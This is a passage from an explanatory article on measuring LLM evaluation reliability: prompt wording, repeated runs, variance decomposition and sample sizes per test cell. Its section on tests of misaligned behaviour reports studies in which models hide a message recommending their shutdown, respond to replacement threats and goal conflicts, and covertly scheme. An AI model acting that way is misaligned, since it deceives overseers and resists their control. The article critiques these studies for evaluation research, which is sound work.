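That range depends on how precise the estimate has to be, so it isn't a general rule. If a prompt has a 10% chance of failing on each run, the failure rate observed in 20 runs has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9/20) = 6.7 percentage points, which falls to 4.2 with 50 runs. An average over 90 prompts needs far fewer runs of each prompt to be equally precise.

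Broadwater also argues that repetition reveals risks that tests with few runs per prompt miss. At temperature zero, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 with three runs per prompt, while their estimated failure rates with 100 runs were 19.5% and 7.8%. But adding runs only makes an average more precise and shouldn't move it in one direction. The three-run test gives half a point to a response that neither refuses explicitly nor does harm. Scored the same way, Gemma's 100-run results amount to 0.805 + 0.141/2 = 0.876. That is 0.10 below its three-run score, about six times the standard error for 270 responses. A difference in how the two tests were run or scored probably explains most of the gap.

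More runs lower the share of prompts with no failures, just as more paraphrases lower the worst-prompt score of Cao and colleagues. Testers can therefore compare such shares only if the number of runs is the same.

The definition of failure matters more than the number of runs. If only harmful responses count as failures, Gemma fails 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%. Including safe responses that don't explicitly refuse raises the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%. Including gibberish as well raises GPT-OSS's rate to 7.8% and leaves Gemma's unchanged. GPT-OSS fails less often by every definition, but Gemma's failure rate ranges from 2.5 to 11 times as high.

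### Why repeats can't replace rewording

Larsen and Broadwater didn't vary the wording of a request, and no number of repeated runs can make up for that. Suppose that two support assistants receive the request about the wedding shoes in four wordings, with these chances of a reply that passes:

| Assistant | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
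| Y | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If a tester runs wording 1 a hundred times, X passes every time and appears perfectly reliable, while Y passes about 75 times. But X fails every customer who uses wording 4, and the two assistants serve customers equally well on average. If the tester runs each wording once, both should pass about three times out of four. That is the right average, but the tester can't tell whether a failure was due to the wording or to chance. To tell X from Y, the tester has to run several wordings several times each.

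Larsen's 92.5% therefore measures how well one run represents other runs of the same prompt, not how well one prompt represents other prompts in its cell. His 876 requests ask for different things, so comparing them can't show the effect of wording.

### Honesty, persuasion and flattery

In a five-day project in mid-2026, a small team tested 14 models, from old Llama models to recent commercial ones. The tests measured whether a model stays honest, tries to persuade the user of something, or tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt, ranging from typos and layout changes to changes of tone and hypothetical framing. The models responded to each original prompt 20 times and to each variation four times, and judge models scored the responses.

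A variation that raised one model's score often lowered another's, and effects rarely carried over from one test to the next. The data didn't clearly support the team's expectations that more capable models would be steadier and that changes of tone would matter more than typos. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, which left little room for variations to push them further.

The evidence was clearest in the sycophancy test, where almost all models' scores differed more between variations than between repeated runs of the original. More than half of the models showed the same tendency in the honesty and persuasion tests, but the difference was less clear.

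Only hypothetical framing consistently made models more sycophantic, and it had more effect on the less capable ones, mainly the Llama models. Part of this effect may come from a change in meaning, because agreeing with a view the user only imagines holding is less serious than agreeing with a false belief the user really holds.

The main weakness is that the project used only seven original prompts, two each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy. All of its roughly 12,000 responses trace back to these seven. For one model and one variation, the honesty test compared eight responses with 40 responses to the originals. If a model is honest half the time, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/8 + 0.25/40) = 0.19, or 19 percentage points, so even a 30-point change could be due to chance.

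More runs would reduce this error, but they wouldn't show whether an effect on three prompts about sycophancy would also appear with a fourth. Each model gave 868 responses. With almost the same number, the team could have run 32 original prompts and all 26 variations of each once (32 × 27 = 864). That design wouldn't show how a variation affects any single prompt, but it would estimate the variation's average effect much better, because the quirks of one prompt would have less influence.

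### Value surveys

Researchers sometimes give language models questionnaires made for people, such as the World Values Survey or the Political Compass Test, and treat the answers as the model's values. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested whether these answers are less stable than answers to factual questions. They used three value surveys and three sets of questions with correct answers, changed the prompts in seven ways, and ran models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero.

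Consistency here means the share of a question's variants that produce the most common answer. If a model answers "agree" to eight of ten variants and "disagree" to two, its consistency is 0.8.

| Change | Factual questions | Value surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
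| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Answers to the value surveys are less stable than answers to questions with a right answer under every kind of prompt change, and the overall difference is significant in a statistical test that accounts for the repeated use of each question. A likely reason is that a model that has learned the right answer gives it a much higher probability than the other options. Several answers to an opinion question may be almost equally probable, so a small change in the prompt can change which one the model picks.

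But the gap is large only when the layout or the options change. It is at most two points for spelling mistakes, synonyms and logically equivalent instructions. The paraphrases changed only the instruction, such as the request to choose one option, so rewording the survey question itself could have a larger effect than the five points in the table.

The figures for reordered options are suspiciously low. Kamal and colleagues describe converting new labels back to the original letters, but for reordered options they mention only keeping track of the correct answer where there is one. If their software compared letters instead of the options they stood for, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent. Excluding the reordered prompts, the averages are 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for surveys, a gap of five points instead of six. The researchers also don't report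 the exact versions or sizes of the models.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a 2025 study that changed the wording of questions and answers in the World Values Survey and found significant effects, similar to biases that survey researchers see in people. The paper also cites evidence that the multiple-choice format itself changes models' answers.

People's answers also depend on how questions are framed and ordered, so some instability doesn't prove that a model lacks values. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) accepts this comparison but argues that changes that preserve a prompt's meaning still shouldn't drastically alter a model's answers. If they do, researchers can't draw reliable conclusions from the answers. To learn whether the support assistant favors the customer or the shop in a dispute, a tester should therefore ask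 in several formats, vary the order of the options, and report how the answers are distributed.

### Tests of misaligned behavior

Some tests give a model a chance to act against the wishes of the people it works for, for example by hiding a message that recommends shutting it down. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran such tests on 23 models in 11 simulated work settings. They varied 12 features of the situation independently, collected over 600,000 responses, and estimated the effect of each feature.

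The researchers measured effects as odds ratios, which makes effects comparable between settings where misbehavior is rare and settings where it is common. If a model misbehaves in 1 of 3 cases, the odds are 1 to 2. An odds ratio of 2 doubles them to 1 to 1, which raises the rate to 1 in 2. The same doubling moves a rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 96% to about 98%.

Six of the features were strategic, meaning they affect whether misbehavior would help the model achieve a goal. Examples are a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goals and the humans' goals. The other six were non-strategic. The two groups explained the models' behavior about equally well.

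This doesn't mean that form matters as much as content. Three of the non-strategic features are instructions that change what the operator is asking for, such as a warning not to do anything humans would disapprove of. Only the other three are close to changes of form: the date of the scenario, the amount of irrelevant text, and the names of the tags around the model's reasoning. None of these three was among the four features with the largest effects, which were a stated goal, a goal conflict, the warning against misbehavior, and instructions about acting independently.

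However, the estimates are averages over many models and settings. Sclar and colleagues found that a format that helps one model often hurts another. If tag names similarly raise misbehavior in some settings and lower it in others, their average effect could be close to zero even if the choice of name strongly affects the result of a single test.

Järviniemi and colleagues also warn of a problem with any attempt to reword such tests. In the first versions of their tests, the models almost never misbehaved, so the researchers had to adjust the settings until they did. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time, whatever the wording, and a tester runs each of 20 wordings ten times. There is an 83% chance that at least one wording produces misbehavior in two or more runs. If the tester keeps that wording and paraphrases it, the rate will probably fall back toward 5%, and the test will seem sensitive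 to wording when the difference was due to chance. To reduce this problem, the researchers tried their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, instead of only on the combination most likely to cause misbehavior.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) study scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its users don't share. They built 400 scenarios and note that earlier tests contained a few dozen at most. The scenarios can include a long-term goal and pressure to pursue it, and they vary in the detail of their hints and the degree of monitoring. Changing any of these features changes the content of the prompt, so the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of wording.

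Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed when the prompt included a goal and a light hint. Rates measured on the resulting 400 scenarios would therefore overstate how often models scheme in ordinary use. The selection may also exaggerate the effect of the goal, which the researchers found to be the strongest cause of scheming. Some scenarios probably passed because a model happened to scheme on that run, and these would show less scheming on a new run even with the goal still in the prompt.

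Outside such selected scenarios, scheming seems to be rare. In the study that Elstner summarizes, models in four realistic settings hardly ever schemed without special prompting. The highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Text written to encourage scheming raised the rates a lot, but text from the system prompts of real products rarely did. With rates this low, a few runs per wording can't show whether wording matters. If one wording leads to scheming in 1% of runs and another in 3%, the chance of seeing no scheming in ten runs is 90% for the first and 74% for the second.

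## Studies that divide the variance among its sources

Test results vary because some questions are harder than others, rewording a question can change the result, and repeated runs of one prompt can differ. Several studies estimate how much each source contributes, and their estimates for the prompt differ widely. On MMLU, Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance to changes in the form of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes less than 3% to it. The two percentages are shares of different totals, and the two studies changed their prompts in different ways.

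### Variance between and within questions

Model A's made-up results illustrate the calculation. The model answered five questions in ten variants each and got 35 of the 50 answers right, so the share p of right answers is 0.7 and the total variance, p(1−p), is 0.21. The table splits this total into two parts.

| Question | Variants answered correctly | Variance within the question | Squared distance from the mean of 0.7 |
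|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 × 0.0 = 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Q2 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Q3 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Q4 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Q5 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average | 70% | 0.142 | 0.068 |

The variance within questions is 0.142 and the variance between questions is 0.068, so about 68% of the total variance of 0.21 lies within questions and 32% between them. The two parts add up to the total in any such table, by the law of total variance.

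The share of the variance that lies between questions is the intraclass correlation. It would be 1 if each question got the same result in all ten variants, and 0 if the model had the same success rate on every question.

### The shares in *Brittlebench*

Romanou and colleagues write the same split in symbols:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Y is the result (1 or 0), D is the question and P is the variant. The first term is the variance of the questions' average results, where each average is taken over that question's variants. It is 0.068 for model A. The second term is the variance of the results among a question's variants, averaged over all questions. It is 0.142 for model A.

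Across all six multiple-choice benchmarks combined, variance within questions made up about half of the total variance for most open models, large and small, and over 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The variance within questions determines how often results change, which its share of the total doesn't show directly. Two randomly chosen variants of a question give different results with probability 2p(1−p), where p is the probability of one of the two possible results. Averaged over many questions, this disagreement rate is twice the variance within questions. If the total variance is 0.20 and half of it lies within questions, two variants disagree on 20% of questions. If the total is 0.16 and a quarter of it lies within questions, they disagree on 8%. The commercial models had a lower total variance and a lower share within questions, so the shares alone understate how much steadier they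 were.

More than half of the variance lay within questions on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions accounted for most of it on TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models are now about equally competent on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in robustness. But the calculation compares each model's results on different questions, not the models with each other, so guessing is another possible explanation. A model that guesses among four options has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 within each question, close to the maximum of 0.25, and models probably guess often on GPQA's graduate-level questions.

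Each prompt ran only once, so these shares are upper bounds on the effect of the changes. The full formula has a third term for differences between repeated runs, which the researchers assume is close to zero.

The shares also depend on which changes the researchers picked. They point out that more aggressive changes would automatically raise the share within questions, so "about half" applies only to these models under these changes. The calculation can also understate the variation within questions, because it misses changes from one wrong answer to another, since both answers count as 0.

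### Repeated runs and new questions

Romanou and colleagues based their split on one in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which uses repeated runs instead of variants. Wang calls the variance between runs of the same question "prediction noise". The variance between questions is "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions.

Data noise matters even for a model that always gives the same answer to a given question. As in the GSM-Symbolic example, a score of about 50% on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 5 points, so a lead of two questions is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

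Wang analyzed results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. When both models in a pair answered the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for models of similar ability, and this shared difficulty cancels out when their scores are compared. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be told apart if the analysis ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

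The share of each kind of noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total was about the same at both.

Wang found that if a model's overall accuracy is p, its success rates on individual questions roughly follow the distribution Beta(p, 1−p). The variance of this distribution is p(1−p)/2, which is half of the total variance, p(1−p). The other half comes from differences between repeated answers to the same prompt. At ordinary temperatures, chance alone could therefore produce a share as large as the one that Romanou and colleagues found for open models in *Brittlebench*. Chance probably played a smaller role in their experiment, since they assume nearly deterministic responses and ran Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, but only repeated runs could show how much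 smaller.

Whether data noise counts as uncertainty depends on what the tester wants to know. In Wang's example of a driving test with published questions, only those questions matter, so the tester can ignore data noise. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call the two possible goals benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its accuracy on all the questions of the same kind that the test could have contained.

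The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be the same number, but their uncertainty differs. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found wider intervals for generalized accuracy, because these must account for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues favor an equation like the one Długosz and colleagues fitted to school mathematics problems, with a random term for the difficulty of each question. It estimates generalized accuracy more precisely than a simple average does, provided its additional assumptions hold.

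Two tasks with the same average score can have very different sources of variance. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example in which models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results on any single problem were more consistent for the table problems, but success rates varied more across table problems than across logic problems. In the extreme case, a model would always solve 83% of the table problems and never solve the rest, while solving each logic problem 83% of the time. Rerunning the same table problems would then add no information, but rerunning the same logic problems would make the estimated score more precise.

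The support assistant's testers want to know its generalized accuracy in each cell, since few customers will have exactly the problems in the test. The testers would learn little about a sixth scenario even if they ran each of the other five a thousand times.

### Creative tasks

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle. Variation is welcome in this task, whereas when answers to an exam question differ, at least some of them are wrong. Each model responded 100 times to each of ten prompts, for 12,000 responses in total. Software rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas.

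| Source of variance | Average originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 36.4% overstates sensitivity to equivalent prompts, because five of the ten prompts do more than reword the request. One adds a statement that the model is the most creative person on the planet, and another adds an instruction to avoid generic ideas. Prompts like these raised originality. The four minor changes (a rewording, a different order of information, typos, and a ban on titles and colons) gave about the same originality as the basic prompt. With only the basic prompt and these four, the prompt's share of the variance would be much smaller.

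Even the ban on colons reduced the number of ideas and made them more alike, with the share of unique ideas falling by 5.9 percentage points. A tester who wants varied suggestions shouldn't assume that such an instruction changes only the format.

Repeated runs account for a much smaller share of the variance in originality than of the variance in the number of ideas. One reason may be that Haase and colleagues scored a response's originality as the mean over all its ideas. Responses contained 48 ideas on average, so a few unusually good or bad ones hardly affect the score. The number of ideas is a single count, so random variation in it isn't averaged out in the same way.

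The combination of model and prompt covers cases where a prompt suits one model better than another. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the creative persona but as low as 11th with other prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with all ten. A company that tests only one model will see this effect as part of that model's sensitivity to the prompt. When the differences between models are left out and the combined effect is added to the prompt's, prompts account for an average of 82% of the remaining variance in originality and 31% of that in the number of ideas. These figures come from one object and one task, so they may not apply to other creative work.

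### Total evaluation error

None of these studies separates the effect of the prompt from that of the judge that grades the responses. Messing does so in a framework called "total evaluation error". It applies generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to decide how many questions and human raters a test needs, and which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains for tests of AI. The framework describes each result as a sum:

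Y = μ + α + φ + τ + λ + αφ + ατ + φτ + αλ + φλ + ε + ρ

Here μ is the overall mean. The next four terms are the shifts caused by the item (α), the prompt variant (φ), the temperature (τ) and the model (λ), which can be the judge or the model under test. Pairs of letters are interactions; for example, αφ is the additional effect of a particular variant on a particular item. The term ε covers more complicated interactions, and ρ is the difference between repeated runs.

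Model A's variance within questions has two parts. The average scores of the ten variants have a variance of 0.042, which corresponds to φ, a shift that affects all five questions. The remaining 0.100 comes from chance and from variants that helped with some questions and hurt with others (αφ). With only five questions, some of the 0.042 is probably due to chance too.

The distinction matters because the two parts behave differently when a tester averages results. With N items, V variants of each and R runs of each variant, the main terms for one model at one temperature are:

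variance of the mean = σ²(α)/N + σ²(φ)/V + σ²(αφ)/(N × V) + σ²(ρ)/(N × V × R)

More items reduce every term except the second. If a template lowers the score on all questions by one point, asking more questions with the same template won't remove the error. With several judges, the differences between them add a similar term, which shrinks only when more judges are used.

Messing estimated the variances for AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and for MMLU. The table gives the largest shares of the variance of the mean, along with the shares for the prompt.

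| Source | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Judge (AILuminate) or tested model (MMLU) | 43.8% | 6.7% |
| Items within a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Item combined with judge or tested model | 16.7% | 10.5% |
| Prompt combined with judge | 12.4% | – |
| Prompt alone | under 0.5% | – |
| All prompt terms together | – | 2.7% |

For AILuminate, three judge models decided whether responses from four other models were safe. They rated 94% of the responses as safe and disagreed mostly about the rest, which were borderline. Terms that involve the judge make up 73% of the variance. Leaving out any one judge gives a share between 68% and 83%, so one unusual judge can't explain the result.

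The figure of under 0.5% for the prompt must refer to the wording of the instructions to the judge. Each item in this study pairs a user's request with a response that a model had already given, so rewording the request could not change the response. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether a model refuses a request in one wording and accepts it in another.

The 0.5% for the wording of the judge's instructions covers only the shift that all judges share. The 12.4% for prompt and judge combined reflects new wordings making some judges stricter relative to the others. A tester with a single judge faces both effects.

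The MMLU study had no judge, and it varied the template around the exam questions. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four templates. When Messing refitted the statistical model with log(p/(1−p)) in place of p, as is common for results that are either right or wrong, the share of variance due to the prompt rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, still far below the share due to the items.

Messing excluded a fifth template because it didn't ask for the same form of answer as the others. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Including the template and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%, changing the conclusion. A single template with missing information, the problem Pecher and colleagues studied, can therefore account for more of the variance than all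 other sources combined.

An AI agent's prompt is part of its harness, which also includes the tools and the program that calls the model again after each step. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents, treating different harnesses as prompt variants. The published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When the intervals also account for the choice of tasks and harness, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

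### How "half" and "under 3%" fit together

Romanou and colleagues report a share of the variance in single results, each from one question in one variant. Messing reports a share of the variance in the mean over 200 questions, with 288 responses per question (eight runs of each combination of four templates, three temperatures and three models).

To see what averaging does, suppose single results have a total variance of 0.16, half between questions and half within them, and no template is better overall than another.

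| Design | Variance from the choice of questions | Variance from within questions | Share within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result | 0.08 | 0.08 | 50% |
| 200 questions, one variant each | 0.08/200 = 0.0004 | 0.08/200 = 0.0004 | 50% |
| 200 questions, four variants each | 0.08/200 = 0.0004 | 0.08/800 = 0.0001 | 20% |

In the second row, flips in opposite directions largely cancel, so they add an error of only √0.0004 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, to the whole test's score. But differences in difficulty average out at the same rate, so the share of variance within questions is still half. That share falls only when each question appears in several variants, as in the third row.

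Repeated runs further reduce the part of the variance due to chance. In the AILuminate data, differences between runs made up a large part of the variance of single ratings but less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean.

Averaging doesn't explain the whole gap. If the 2.7% for MMLU consists entirely of effects on individual questions, undoing the average over four templates raises it to 10.8. The differences between questions are about 80, so the 10.8 is 12% of the two combined. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a flip that affects only one of the three models counts under ε, but it's still far below the "more than half" that Romanou and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

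The rest of the difference probably comes from how the studies changed their prompts. Romanou and colleagues put typos into about half of the words and added rows of quotation marks, whereas Messing's templates had to leave the questions and the answer format unchanged. The *Brittlebench* figure also averages over some weak models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and includes chance variation between runs.

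The choice of prompt can account for a small share of the variance on 200 questions but a large share on a bigger test. Wang shows that random influences average out over questions only if they act on each question separately. Random draws during a response do, but other influences, such as random choices during a model's training, can affect many answers at once. A template that all questions share can too, which is why the prompt's share of the variance can grow as questions are added.

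The scores of Messing's four templates span 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If a tester uses one template for 200 questions, the table's variances imply a combined error of √0.0008, or 2.8 points, from the other sources, so the template adds little to the total error. With 10,000 questions, the error from the other sources falls to 0.4 points, and the template becomes the largest source of error.

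Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. Judge models rated the same replies, and the goal was to estimate the average of their ratings over three judges and five wordings of the judges' instructions. Messing used a single judge and wording to calculate intervals that should have contained this average 95% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the intervals came reasonably close to that rate. With 2,000, they contained the average only 78% of the time, because they had become narrower without moving closer to the right value.

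### Flips in a small cell

A cell, by contrast, contains too few scenarios for flips to cancel. Suppose the testers of the support assistant write five scenarios for a cell, in one variant each, and the variances are again 0.08 between scenarios and 0.08 within them. The flips alone give the cell's pass rate a standard deviation of √(0.08/5) = 0.126, or 12.6 points, compared with 2 points for 200 questions. The choice of scenarios alone would also give 12.6 points. Because variances add, the two together give √(0.16/5) = 0.179, or 17.9 points.

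If the testers repeat the test with new variants of the same five scenarios, each result has a 2 × 0.08 = 16% chance of changing. The chance that at least one of the five changes is 1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%, and each change moves the cell's pass rate by 20 points. In a benchmark of 200 questions, about 32 results would change. The gains and losses would nearly balance, so the score would typically move by less than 3 points.

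A steadier model helps, but not enough to make five prompts reliable. If only a quarter of the variance lies within scenarios, close to the lower limit that Romanou and colleagues report for the commercial models, each result has an 8% chance of changing, and there is a 34% chance that at least one of the five changes.

Writing each scenario in four variants would halve the error from flips, from 12.6 to 6.3 points. It would not reduce the other 12.6 points of error, which come from having only five scenarios.

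The test suite's overall score can hide this variation. With five scenarios in each of the support assistant's 36 cells, the average pass rate over the whole suite has a standard deviation of only 17.9/√36 = 3 points. The testers could run the suite twice and get almost the same overall score, even though many individual cells had changed by 20 points or more.

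## How many instances a cell needs to estimate a rate

The support assistant's testers want to know whether a customer's mood affects its replies. They write two requests and run each 60 times. One is from a calm customer, the student whom the shop charged twice for a laptop, and the other is from a distressed customer, the woman with the wedding shoes. The replies to the student all pass, and the replies to the woman all fail. Chance differences between runs can't explain this, but mood may not be the cause, because the requests differ in many other ways.

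This result can easily occur even when mood has no effect. If the assistant always passes 80% of scenarios and always fails the other 20%, there is a 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% chance that two randomly chosen scenarios get opposite results and the test shows 60 passes against none. Running the same two scenarios more times would only make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

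Testers who blame the woman's mood commit the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment Clark used to explain it in 1973. Two researchers each test whether people spell nouns or verbs better, when there is actually no difference. Each picks a few nouns and verbs at random and recruits plenty of participants. One happens to pick easy nouns and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns, while the other happens to pick easy verbs and finds the reverse. Both results are correct for the words on the lists, but neither holds for nouns and verbs in general, because the words, like the participants, are only a sample.

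Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the participants or only the words as a sample could produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

Wells and Windschitl write in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) that an experiment with one example per category has a functional sample size of one, however many people take part. Their strongest example is a set of studies on whether jurors believe children. Some found children less credible than adults, some more credible, and some found no difference. Most used film of one child and one adult giving the same scripted testimony. When Wells and two colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within age groups than between them. A random eight-year-old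 had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a random adult.

To help notice the problem, Wells and Windschitl also suggest describing the result by the example instead of the category. "The assistant failed the woman with the wedding shoes" sounds much less general than "the assistant fails distressed customers".

The statistical remedy is to treat both samples as random. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) recommend mixed models for this in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*. Długosz and colleagues fitted such a model to school mathematics problems, with a random term for each problem.

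Ball and colleagues demonstrated the fallacy by asking GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in random lists of the words "mango" and "peach", with 500 new lists per condition. With 15 words per list, GPT-4 was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% when it came after. The usual 95% margin for 500 trials would be about ±4 points, but it includes only the error from the choice of lists, so the true margin is at least that large. With 20 words per list, replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%. GPT-4 is an old model, and the prompts didn't ask it to reason step by step, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The margin would be just as misleading for any model whose results depend on something the tester held constant.

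### The variance of a cell's result

To estimate a cell's pass rate, the testers draw S scenarios, write V variants of each, and run each variant R times. Each result is a sum:

Y = m + A(scenario) + B(variant) + C(run)

Here m is the pass rate over all the scenarios and variants that belong in the cell. A is the amount by which a scenario is easier or harder than average, B is the further effect of the variant, and C is the chance difference between runs. Let a, b and c be the variances of these three terms. The mean of n independent draws has one nth of the variance of a single draw. The cell's result averages S values of A, S × V values of B, and S × V × R values of C, so:

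variance of the cell's result = a/S + b/(SV) + c/(SVR)

This is Messing's formula without the term for a shared template, because each scenario gets its own variants. Adding scenarios reduces all three terms, adding variants reduces two, and adding runs reduces only the last.

Suppose the true pass rate is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and let a = 0.08, b = 0.04 and c = 0.04. These values are made up. The testers can make at most 60 calls to the model. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance of the estimated pass rate.

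| Scenarios | Variants of each | Runs of each variant | Variance | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0.0027 | ±10 points |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 0.0053 | ±14 points |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 0.0147 | ±24 points |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 0.0873 | ±58 points |
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 0.1207 | ±68 points |

With a margin of 58 or 68 points around 80%, the testers would learn almost nothing about the cell. The margin isn't meaningful as an interval because it extends past 100%.

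The margin for six scenarios assumes that the testers already know the variances. If they estimate the variances from the six scenario averages, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.57 and the margin rises to ±31 points. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that all methods for grouped data become highly unreliable with very few groups, such as fewer than five, and recommends treating such results as descriptive.

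The value of c in the example is realistic for at least one kind of task. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 LeetCode programming problems, with two templates and five runs of each. The intraclass correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. The correlation in the example is (0.08 + 0.04)/0.16 = 0.75.

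About 80% of the problems passed all five runs or failed all five, so rerunning them added little. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and caution that these limits could differ at higher temperatures.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of c. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the test. The variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 between runs. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the answer it finds more probable, so its chance of being correct becomes 1 if it was above one half and 0 otherwise. This removes the variance between runs but raises the variance between questions to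 1/4, the same as the previous total. More runs could have reduced that previous total, but they no longer help, so the tester would need more questions. The tester may also have measured the model at a temperature that no customer will use.

### Measuring the variances in a pilot

The testers can estimate a, b and c by counting disagreements, because two results disagree with a probability of twice the variance that separates them:

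- Two runs of one instance disagree with probability 2c, which is 8% in the example.
- Two variants of one scenario, run once each, disagree with probability 2(b + c), or 16%.
- Two different scenarios disagree with probability 2(a + b + c), or 32%.

A pilot with 20 scenarios, two variants of each and two runs of each variant takes 80 calls. About three of its 40 pairs of runs would disagree, so the estimate of c would be rough. Pooling the pilots of several cells helps if their variances are similar. In Zhou and colleagues' data, two or three runs on half of the problems were enough to estimate the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. They regard estimating this correlation as the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark, since a single run per problem can't show how much of the variance is chance.

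### When scenarios are expensive

Sixty scenarios are better than six if each call costs the same and the scenarios are free. In practice, somebody who knows the refund rules has to write each scenario and list the acceptable replies. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per problem that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget. The same calculation works for variants with one run each. If a scenario costs as much as k calls, the best number of variants is:

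V = √(k × (b + c)/a)

In the example, (b + c)/a is 1, so if a scenario costs as much as nine calls, the best number of variants per scenario, k, is √9 = 3. The price of 600 calls then covers 50 scenarios in three variants each, with a margin of ±9 points. Sixty scenarios in one variant or 33 in nine variants would cost about the same and give ±10 points, so the exact choice of k matters little. Under these assumptions, and only if variants are cheap to write and check, a new variant is always better than another run, because it averages out b as well as c.

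Messing compared ways to allocate a fixed number of calls on MMLU. One plan ran every question three times with one prompt. Another added new questions until all 200 had been used and only then added prompts. The first plan had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the second.

### The design effect

Sixty results from six scenarios contain less information than 60 results from 60 scenarios. The design effect is the factor by which this grouping increases the variance of the mean:

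design effect = 1 + (g − 1)ρ

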